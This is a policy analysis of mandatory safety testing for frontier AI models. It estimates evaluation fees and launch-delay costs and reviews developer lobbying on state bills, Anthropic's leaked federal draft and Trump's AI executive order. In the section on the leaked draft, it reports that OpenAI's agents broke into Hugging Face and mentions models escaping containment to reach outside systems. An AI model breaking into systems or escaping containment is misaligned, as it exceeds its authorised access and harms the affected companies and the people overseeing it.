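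This competition limits how much a leading developer can charge and makes delays more harmful to it. A four-week delay would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. Developers of open-weight models might also have to wait if the law covered them, but versions already online would remain available.

The harm from halting one supplier depends on what the regulator halts. If a regulator holds back a new AI model, existing customers can keep using the old one, so the developer cannot warn of a shortage as an infant formula maker can. Customers lose only the improvement, though that could be valuable if, for instance, the new model were better at finding security flaws.

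Ordering a developer to withdraw a model already in use would be far more disruptive than testing it before release. OpenAI has around one billion users, and many businesses have built software around a particular developer's models. Rivals could take on some of these customers and eventually rent the chips the halted company no longer needed, an option other formula makers did not have when Abbott's factory shut. This would take time, because compute was already scarce enough in 2026 to push rental prices up by about 30 per cent. Reliable estimates of the damage are hard to find. A developer's structural power is therefore probably weak when officials want to test a model before release and much stronger when they want to recall one.

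### What testing costs

Running an automated safety test costs very little. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), researchers tested seven AI agents on about 1,000 tasks each and estimated that the models' providers would charge $1,500 in total. Their listed prices and quantities imply a total closer to $2,400, but either sum is negligible for a developer.

Testing costs vary enormously between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives estimates at April 2025 prices for GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese one. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, cost an estimated $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. The most expensive test listed, which gives AI assistants long practical tasks, cost an estimated $1,265 on GPT-4.5.

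The cost of testing AI models has generally been rising because newer models are larger and reason at greater length before they answer. Running SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, costs thousands of dollars on some models, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is too much for many academic groups that want to test models independently. The cost is still tiny compared with a leading developer's budget. If Anthropic ran a $1,265 test 10,000 times, it would spend about $12.7 million, or 0.03 per cent of its current annual spending on compute.

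None of these figures includes staff time, which probably costs much more. People have to design the tests, look for ways around a model's safeguards and decide whether a worrying result is real. If four specialists each earn $300,000 a year, having them study one model for three months costs $300,000, about 200 times the cost of testing all seven agents in *Risky-Bench*.

A full audit takes even more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions as well as its models, which would involve interviewing staff and reading confidential records. The paper describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible,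 so any estimate of their cost would be very uncertain.

Evaluators' fees are mostly secret. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer that objects to evaluators' fees could publish what it already pays.

Official estimates of what the rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union would cost developers are hard to find. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. These will be annual from 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has few of either, so forecasting the cost requires guessing how much the auditors will check.

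### Fees and delay in a worked example

Since real fees are unknown, an example has to assume one. Suppose a law requires three outside evaluations a year at $1 million each. Suppose also that testing holds up one new model for four weeks, and that the developer expected this model to add 10 per cent to its annual revenue. The cost for the year is then

n × f + g × R × w ÷ 52

where n is the number of evaluations, f the fee for each, R the developer's annual revenue, g the proportion that the new model would add to it, and w the delay in weeks.

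A developer earning $60 billion a year would pay $3 million in fees. If it expected the new model to bring in $6 billion a year, or about $115 million a week, a four-week delay would cost it $462 million in revenue, about 150 times the fees. The table shows the same calculation for smaller developers.

| Annual revenue | Fees ($ million) | Fees as a share of revenue (per cent) | Revenue lost to delay ($ million) | Lost revenue as a share of the total (per cent) |
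| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $500 million | 3 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| $60 billion | 3 | 0.005 | 462 | 0.8 |

Delay from mandatory testing takes the same share of revenue from every developer, while fees take a far larger share from small ones. Fees are the larger cost for developers with revenue below $390 million, and delay is the larger cost for those above it.

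The $462 million probably overstates the lost profit. Serving a new model's customers takes a lot of computing, and if that cost half the revenue, the developer would lose $231 million. The loss would be smaller still if some sales were only postponed, but larger if customers left for a rival. Even if the figure were halved or doubled, delay would cost a developer of this size far more than fees. That would remain true if fees were much higher, since at $20 million an evaluation the developer would pay only $60 million.

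### Testing while development continues

Developers can avoid much of the delay if evaluators start before the model is finished. If three of the four weeks of testing overlap with development, the launch is delayed by one week and the largest developer loses $115 million instead of $462 million. If all four weeks overlap, the developer pays only the $3 million in fees.

But evaluators would then be testing a version that the public never uses. Developers often change a model in its last weeks, and a change could remove a safeguard or add an ability. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining occasional deep assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. For a launch, a law could similarly require the long tests on a nearly finished model and a short repeat of the most important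 ones on the final version.

An annual audit like the one in Illinois need not delay any launch, because auditors can examine the company's practices throughout the year. The delay in the example occurs only if a law or the developer's own policy requires the developer to wait for a result before release.

When a test finds a fault that takes two weeks to fix, the cost of that delay is part of the cost of fixing the fault. The developer should not count it as a cost of testing unless the company would have been happy to release the model with the fault.

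Long queues are a more serious worry. Suppose five developers finish models in the same month and only one team is qualified to test them, taking four weeks per model. The last developer waits 20 weeks, and at $115 million a week it loses $2.3 billion. This is a good argument for more evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues also want, but a weaker one against testing, because the largest developers could easily help pay for the extra evaluators. If a second team cost $10 million a year and spared one of these developers a single week's delay, the developer would save more than $100 million overall.

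### Which developers could not afford it

The largest developers can clearly afford the fees. Anthropic spent $3 million on compute about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They could probably survive the delay too, since $462 million would have covered only about four days of that compute. But that sum is large enough to explain why a company might fight hard against a rule that made it wait. When such a company says that testing costs too much, officials should ask how many weeks it would add and which of those weeks could overlap with development, because those answers are easier to check than a sales forecast.

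Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the test is likely to prevent, not on whether the developer can afford it. The developer's lost revenue also differs from the public's loss, because some of the money goes to rivals and some stays with customers who keep using an older model.

The cost objection is often sound for small developers. For a company with $50 million in revenue, three evaluations at $1 million each would take 6 per cent of that revenue, which might be more than its entire profit. But California's SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for larger companies. All three laws use a $500 million revenue threshold and apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law also covers only models whose compute cost more than $100 million. Three evaluations would add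 less than 3 per cent to the compute bill for any such model.

The uncertainty about fees therefore matters most for developers just above the revenue threshold. A developer earning $510 million would pay about 0.6 per cent of its revenue for three evaluations if each cost $1 million. If a thorough evaluation turned out to cost $20 million, it would pay almost 12 per cent, and a legislator would have good reason to require fewer.

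## What AI developers did when governments proposed mandatory testing

If fees are trivial for the largest AI developers and delay is expensive, those companies should object more to delays than to fees. Since 2024, legislators have made several proposals to which they could raise such objections. The companies have not always taken the same side. Anthropic supports the strictest state proposal so far, in Massachusetts, while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

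### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to check models for catastrophic risks before release if they cost more than $100 million to train, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A coalition that included NetChoice and the R Street Institute urged him to veto the bill, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

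Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced the milder SB 53 the next year. It requires the largest developers to write safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (MultiState, 2025). An earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to answer opponents. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying if they had signed up to similar federal or European arrangements. The version Newsom signed in September 2025 did not require any developer to let outsiders examine its models.

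In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores drafted the RAISE Act to address many of the objections to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to adopt a safety policy before releasing a frontier model, according to the Kiowa County Press. The policy had to guard against critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people.

A month earlier, several trade groups and R Street had complained of a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). This objection to acting before any harm occurs would apply to almost any testing law, however little it cost. Jack Clark of Anthropic had a narrower worry, that the bill's fines could endanger smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring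 it closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the result while calling for a federal law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. That pattern could result from successful lobbying, or from legislators sensibly dropping duties that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

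### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois then went further than California or New York. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that an auditor will check once a year whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. A developer with a weak safety plan could therefore pass by following it.

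OpenAI has since recommended the Illinois law as a model for other states. It also supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers that published safety reports from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill. SB 3444 was mainly about lawsuits, but fear of lawsuits is one reason for developers to test their models voluntarily.

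### Massachusetts and evaluation every 120 days

The Massachusetts proposal would have outsiders examine the models themselves as well as the company's paperwork. An earlier version, which a committee included in a large economic development bill, was much weaker. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, it required large developers to set safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue violators. It also set up a commission to consider outside audits, but did not require them. The Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated 23 July, contains the stricter text, and the bill the Senate passed that day included the new outside evaluations of models.

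Under the amendment, a large frontier developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. The report would also have to cover models that the company used only internally, if they were much more capable than anything it had released. An outside auditor would check the company's compliance every year, much as in Illinois.

At least once every 120 days, an outside evaluator would also make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. The evaluator would judge how far the models could automate AI research, review the developer's latest risk report, and state whether it disagreed with any of the report's claims. Ryan reported that the public would see the evaluation, with some redactions, but that the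 state could not use the findings to halt development.

The deadlines imply three or four evaluations a year. An evaluation must also follow each risk report, so a developer that updated its report every 180 days might need four, while one on a 120-day cycle could manage with three. At the $1 million per evaluation assumed earlier, four evaluations and an audit at the same price would cost $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $60 billion, and 1 per cent for one earning $500 million.

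Ryan quoted Anthropic as calling the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the dangers legislators feared. It preferred that states follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine.

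OpenAI argued for copying Illinois in letters to legislators on 18 and 19 August, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers could not be sure what results to expect or whether they were complying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that safety groups sided with Anthropic.

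The state's House of Representatives considered an amendment that would have required only a yearly audit. On 7 July 2026 two trade groups, the CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to oppose it. The next day the House passed its version of the bill without any AI rules, a decision that CommonWealth Beacon attributed to House leaders. The letter may not have influenced that decision, because Governor Maura Healey had also left AI rules out of her original proposal and House leaders may never have wanted them.

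A committee of six legislators has since been trying to reconcile the two versions. In mid-November a State House reporter said in NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) that nobody outside the talks knew much about how they were going. Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that the legislature would finish all 13 of its outstanding bills. Any bill that does not reach the governor before the term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. Lisinski (2026) reported in *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest* that on 3 December legislators still could not say whether every unfinished bill would reach the governor.

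If the bill fails, that alone will not show that the companies defeated its AI rules. The bill also covers housing, scientific research, electric scooters and machines used in cryptocurrency scams, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), and legislators could fail to agree on any of these. A final bill that dropped only the evaluations would be better evidence that the companies had defeated them.

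| Proposal | Main safety duty | Positions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Risk assessment before release and a yearly outside audit | Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade groups against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after changes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | A published safety framework, with no outside audit | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count | Signed, September 2025 |
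| RAISE Act, New York | A safety policy before release | Trade groups against; Anthropic had reservations; Anthropic and OpenAI supported the amended act | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | A yearly outside audit | OpenAI recommends it to other states | Signed, July 2026 |
| Senate amendment, Massachusetts | A yearly outside audit and an evaluation every 120 days | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Google against | Undecided on 3 December 2026 |

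### How often opponents cited cost

The Massachusetts dispute is the best place to sort the objections, because two companies and two sets of trade groups gave reasons within a few weeks of each other. The main complaint in CCIA and SIIA (2026), the letter about the House amendment, was that no credible system for auditing AI yet exists, which CCIA also argued in California. In the other letter, *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, Mahoney (2026) asked legislators on behalf of the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group, to drop or substantially revise the Senate's requirements.

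| Objector | Cost | Delay | Conflicting or duplicate state laws | Secrecy | Lack of standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCIA and SIIA | Yes | No | No | No | Main ground |
| Massachusetts High Technology Council | Yes | No | Main ground | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No | Main ground |

Two of the four objectors mentioned the cost of complying, but neither made it their main objection. The definition of compliance cost used here includes delay, which raises the number to three. Four objectors in one state are too few to support a general rule, and companies may say other things in private meetings. They may also have cost in mind when they use broader terms. For example, the Council warned that the rules would make Massachusetts less attractive for AI research and computing infrastructure.

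Both letters that mention compliance costs emphasise small companies. CCIA and SIIA wrote of burdens on the "small businesses and startups who can afford such burdens the least", and Mahoney asked that any law recognise the difficulties of start-ups. But the proposed House amendment and the Senate text both put the auditing duty on large frontier developers. The cost would reach start-ups only indirectly, for instance if a large developer raised its prices, and $5 million a year would hardly make a large developer do so. Neither letter gave an estimate in dollars, so officials had no figure to check against the record of earlier forecasts.

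Large developers have an obvious reason not to say they can't afford testing. A company earning tens of billions of dollars would get little sympathy for objecting to a $5 million cost, whereas legislators in every state worry about start-ups.

OpenAI's warning about delay is more serious, because a few weeks' delay could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and keep a useful security tool from the people who need it. But the Senate amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. An evaluation might still slow a launch if the same staff had to prepare the model and answer the evaluator's questions, or if the company did not want to release a model just before a critical report came out. OpenAI could support its claim by estimating how many weeks each would add.

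A developer could comply with both states' rules, because Illinois requires one audit a year and Massachusetts would require that and more. The complaint about inconsistent state laws is therefore weaker than it sounds, although a developer might have to pay for two very similar compliance audits. Massachusetts could avoid this waste by accepting an audit that the developer had already commissioned for Illinois.

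Secrecy is a legitimate concern, since an evaluator would see a developer's most capable models and unredacted safety documents. The amendment lets the company restrict note-taking and copying and require evaluators to work on its premises. Eight days after the amendment's date, Mahoney asked for protection of models, data and trade secrets but did not explain why the amendment's measures would not be enough.

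The objection about standards is the strongest of the five. The amendment supports part of it by directing the state's attorney general to publish standards for qualifying evaluators and to consider licensing them. The attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to do this. Evaluations could start as early as January 2027, or 180 days after a company first counted as a large frontier developer, whichever was later. Some developers could therefore have to hire evaluators months before the standards were ready.

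CCIA and SIIA wanted Massachusetts to begin with a study instead, as Virginia has done. Virginia's technology department is to examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what standards evaluators could use and what overseeing them would cost. These are sensible questions, but a study that did not commit the state to act would let opponents raise the same objection when it ended.

### The contest over a national law

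OpenAI had told Massachusetts legislators to copy Illinois but later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, Shopifreaks reported. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules. A national law could be stricter than the Massachusetts proposal or much weaker. The details of such a law, particularly whether it would override state rules and what it would replace them with, matter more for judging the company's motives than the call itself.

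Opponents of preemption had worried about this for months. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and allied groups, including a teachers' union, urged a legislator to leave negotiations over a federal AI bill and publicly refuse to support any bill that overrode state law.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, is before the House of Representatives. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month to override only state laws less strict than it. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without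 him. The sponsors' party positions will matter less from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

"Floor" preemption of this kind would leave Massachusetts free to require its evaluations, so a company that wanted one set of rules might dislike the rewritten bill as much as a company that wanted weak rules. A better way to tell them apart is to ask whether each would accept a national law as strict as the Massachusetts proposal, since a company that objected only to inconsistent rules should accept one.

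### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic faces the same question because it has also proposed a federal law that would override some state laws. Its draft leaked in September 2026 after the company shared it with a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, criticised the draft and then responded to a public defence of it by Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team.

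Cimino wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow. He thought common federal rules made sense for incident reports and public disclosure of testing. The leaked draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability to the states. He promised to make clearer that states would also keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators, which suggests the draft was unclear on this. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard, and judged it weaker on balance than the FRONTIER Act.

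The sharpest disagreement was over a provision in the draft that would let the Commerce Department, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over workplace hazards and chemicals, and argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials might abuse the power. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

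Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He also pointed out that the developer would pick the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This arrangement is likely to lead to information capture, although a sufficiently independent evaluator could reduce the risk. Cimino said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

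Critics also objected to the draft's definition of serious harm as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without causing harm on that scale. Mowshowitz thought any reasonable person would want such an event reported. Cimino replied that the threshold came from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. The draft also required developers to report when a model escaped its containment and gained access to outside systems, so they would still have had to report some incidents of this kind. Another provision let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

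Cimino explained the inclusion of preemption by saying that some members of Congress would not pass an AI law without it. Obernolte's reluctance to sign the rewritten FRONTIER Act is consistent with that. Mowshowitz saw no reason to offer the concession in September, when Congress seemed likely to change hands within weeks. He suspected that Anthropic had put its business interests first in the provision on blocking models, but his only evidence is the draft's wording, which might equally reflect a guess about what Congress would accept.

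### What could explain the companies' positions

The corrosive view explains much of the opposition. SB 53 lost its audit requirement before becoming law, and the two largest opponents in Massachusetts are companies that the evaluations would inconvenience. The Massachusetts High Technology Council's letter also fits this view, since the Council asked legislators to keep $75 million of public money for AI and emerging technologies and to remove or rewrite the testing rules. Stigler expected powerful industries to prefer entry barriers to subsidies, but the Council asked for the subsidy and lighter rules.

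OpenAI's support for the Illinois law fits this view less well, because the law requires an audit. OpenAI may accept an outside check on whether it keeps its own promises but resist an outside judgement on whether its models are dangerous. A bad result from the second would embarrass the company far more. Anthropic's federal draft shows that a company can support a strict state bill and still weaken regulation, because a weak national law could undo what a strong state law had achieved.

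Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is hard to explain as an attempt to create a barrier to entry, because they would cost all the largest developers about the same and exempt start-ups. A requirement that took less than 0.01 per cent of revenue could not drive OpenAI or Google out of the market. Anthropic might gain a smaller advantage if it were better prepared than its rivals. Cimino mentioned the company's own experience with evaluators, and CommonWealth Beacon linked its position to its "self-branding as a safety-conscious AI company". A strict law could help that reputation, but Anthropic might also sincerely support safety, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

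Trade groups have warned more often than anyone else that mandatory evaluations would endanger small companies. OpenAI and Google opposed the evaluations, even though large developers would have a reason to welcome them if the trade groups were right, because the evaluations would keep out new competitors.

The developers' objections are strongest on standards, since even the Massachusetts Senate accepted that the state would have to develop some. They are weaker on cost, for which the two letters gave no figures, and on delay, which the amendment does not require. Legislators could address the objection about standards by starting the evaluations as soon as the attorney general published them, or on a fixed date if they were late. This would answer the only objection Google is reported to have made, but OpenAI would still have to show how many weeks the evaluations would add.

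## Whether governments have deferred to AI developers

AI companies have told governments what they want, but a company can ask for weak rules without getting them. Researchers have studied the industry's influence by interviewing experts, reading news reports and counting the sources that companies cite, but these methods rarely show an official deferring to a company. Reporting on a single decision can provide more direct evidence. In May 2026 President Donald Trump cancelled a plan for the American government to examine advanced AI models before their release, and 12 days later he signed a version with a shorter review.

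### What experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another said developers had no reason to seek barriers yet, because they had not turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer applies, because the largest developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

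Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. A company sets the agenda when it shapes which problems officials consider, for instance by telling them that regulation would help China win an arms race in AI. Experts in nine interviews mentioned companies managing information, often by withholding details of how they built their models. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel at the time.

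These answers record informed opinion from before the main fights over testing bills, so they don't show what governments did later. Wei and colleagues found their experts partly through referrals and invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Seventeen interviews can reveal a range of worries but are too few to measure how common each one is.

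### What counts of articles and citations can show

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage of AI policy around the European negotiations of late 2023 and three international AI summits. They checked the articles against a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and recorded 249 instances. At least one mechanism appeared in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

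Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the 85 per cent figure is not the share of AI policy that industry had captured. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or ignoring privacy law, can occur without an official giving way to anyone. Others depend on a judgement about whether an argument is true. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles and is sometimes true.

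The choice of articles also had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared and in 3 per cent of those from Reuters. People who study capture naturally share stories about lobbying, although Reuters may also miss lobbying that happens in private. Labelling the articles required a lot of interpretation. Two team members read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

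Tran and colleagues studied the sources that people cite when they comment on federal AI policy. They collected responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten agencies. After removing duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, they used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil-society groups and universities cited roughly seven to ten. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

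Tran and colleagues found the opposite of the citation pattern expected if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical literature. They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. But citation counts can miss the most important information, such as unpublished test results that a developer describes without a citation or withholds entirely. Tran and colleagues also excluded appended reports and could not tell whether any citation changed an official's mind.

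Companies may also leave citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. An agency that receives a brief letter from a developer may still hear the industry's case in detail from the developer's association.

### The plan to examine models before release

The cancelled plan began with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners because hackers could have used its ability to find security flaws. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order with substantial input from technology companies. Under the draft, developers would have given the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could find weaknesses and prepare defences before anyone exploited them.

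Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, pointed to a clause in the leaked draft that barred interpreting the order as authority for compulsory licensing. He also noted that the draft directed prosecutors to pursue people who used AI to break into computers, but made participation voluntary for the companies that built the models.

Trump called off a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI and cybersecurity when some of the invited technology executives were already on their way. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

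### Who intervened

The evidence is strongest for David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Three officials briefed him on the order that week, and he said he could live with it but wanted a shorter review. He began raising objections late on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling anyone, according to a Politico account summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

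Accounts of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles conflict. The Washington Post reported that both men contacted Trump in the hours before the ceremony and helped change his mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also placed their conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's account false, said he still did not know what the order contained, and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about the timing of Zuckerberg's call, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Both sides could be partly right if Trump postponed the ceremony after hearing from Sacks, then spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg before deciding what to do with the order.

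Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the industry's push against the order worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and to the vice president's staff, who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

The developers were divided, so an official could not have deferred to all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary plan, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Other companies wanted a review of only 14 days.

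### The objections to the plan

Sacks and his allies argued that the system would be voluntary in name only, because companies would be afraid to release a model without the government's approval. This was their best argument, since a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. But it would have been a better reason to add protections for companies that declined than to abandon the review.

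Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relayed the Washington Post's reporting, described two other objections and the officials' replies. Sacks worried that reviews would delay even small updates to existing models. Officials answered that the order covered only new frontier models. He also warned that a later administration could use the system against companies. Officials replied that a later administration would not be bound by Trump's order and could write a stricter one whether or not Trump signed this one.

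The earlier example of a large developer that expects a new model to bring in $6 billion a year gives a rough idea of how much money depended on the length of the review. The last column compares the length of each review with the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in the first half of 2026.

| Length of review (days) | Revenue lost if the launch waits ($ million) | Share of a four-month lead (per cent) |
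| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 230 | 12 |
| 30 | 490 | 25 |
| 90 | 1,480 | 75 |

A company had good reason to fight over the difference between the last two rows. These rows are close to the worst case, though, because the draft allowed for *up to* 90 days and a developer could have shared a nearly finished model while continuing to work on it.

Some objections were unrelated to cost. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws when other agencies had more experience. The source also asked whether companies could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to test it. Careful redrafting could have resolved both issues.

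### The order Trump signed in June

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with the help of the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump approved the order on 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

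The administration changed little else of substance. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences in the section on early access. The government's maximum review fell from 90 days to 30, and officials now had to consult the commerce secretary. BGR says the 30 days come before a developer shares its model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, while most news reports say they come before public release. If BGR is right, the public might wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would need time with the model too.

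Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called President Trump's executive order on AI an important step, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). But the order did not require anyone to share a model (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026), and leading developers already let a government centre test their models voluntarily. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

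### Whether the cancellation was capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a critic to start with an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove. Congress had passed no law on testing AI models, so existing statutes cannot provide that account, but the June order offers a substitute. The administration accepted in the order that the government should be able to test the most advanced models for national security threats before their release. If such testing served the public interest on 2 June, it probably also did on 21 May.

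The right length of review is harder to determine. Agencies would find more flaws in 90 days than in 30, but a long review could keep a useful defensive tool from the people who need it. A critic would have to show that the flaws agencies find after day 30 justify the delay. If most serious flaws turn up in the first two weeks, the companies were right to call 90 days excessive.

The critic must next show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. It clearly moved in the direction some companies wanted, since Trump cancelled the plan and then brought it back with the review cut from 90 days to 30, though some companies had sought 14. But capture requires a consistent or repeated shift, and Trump reversed most of this one within two weeks. The industry's interest is also unclear, because two leading developers supported the original plan.

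Intent is easier to prove, since Sacks called the president to stop the order and companies asked for a shorter review. It is harder to tell whom Sacks represented. He was a venture capitalist, but he had also been Trump's adviser and had long opposed this kind of regulation. A critic would need evidence that he acted for companies with something to lose, and not simply from conviction, to count his call as industry influence.

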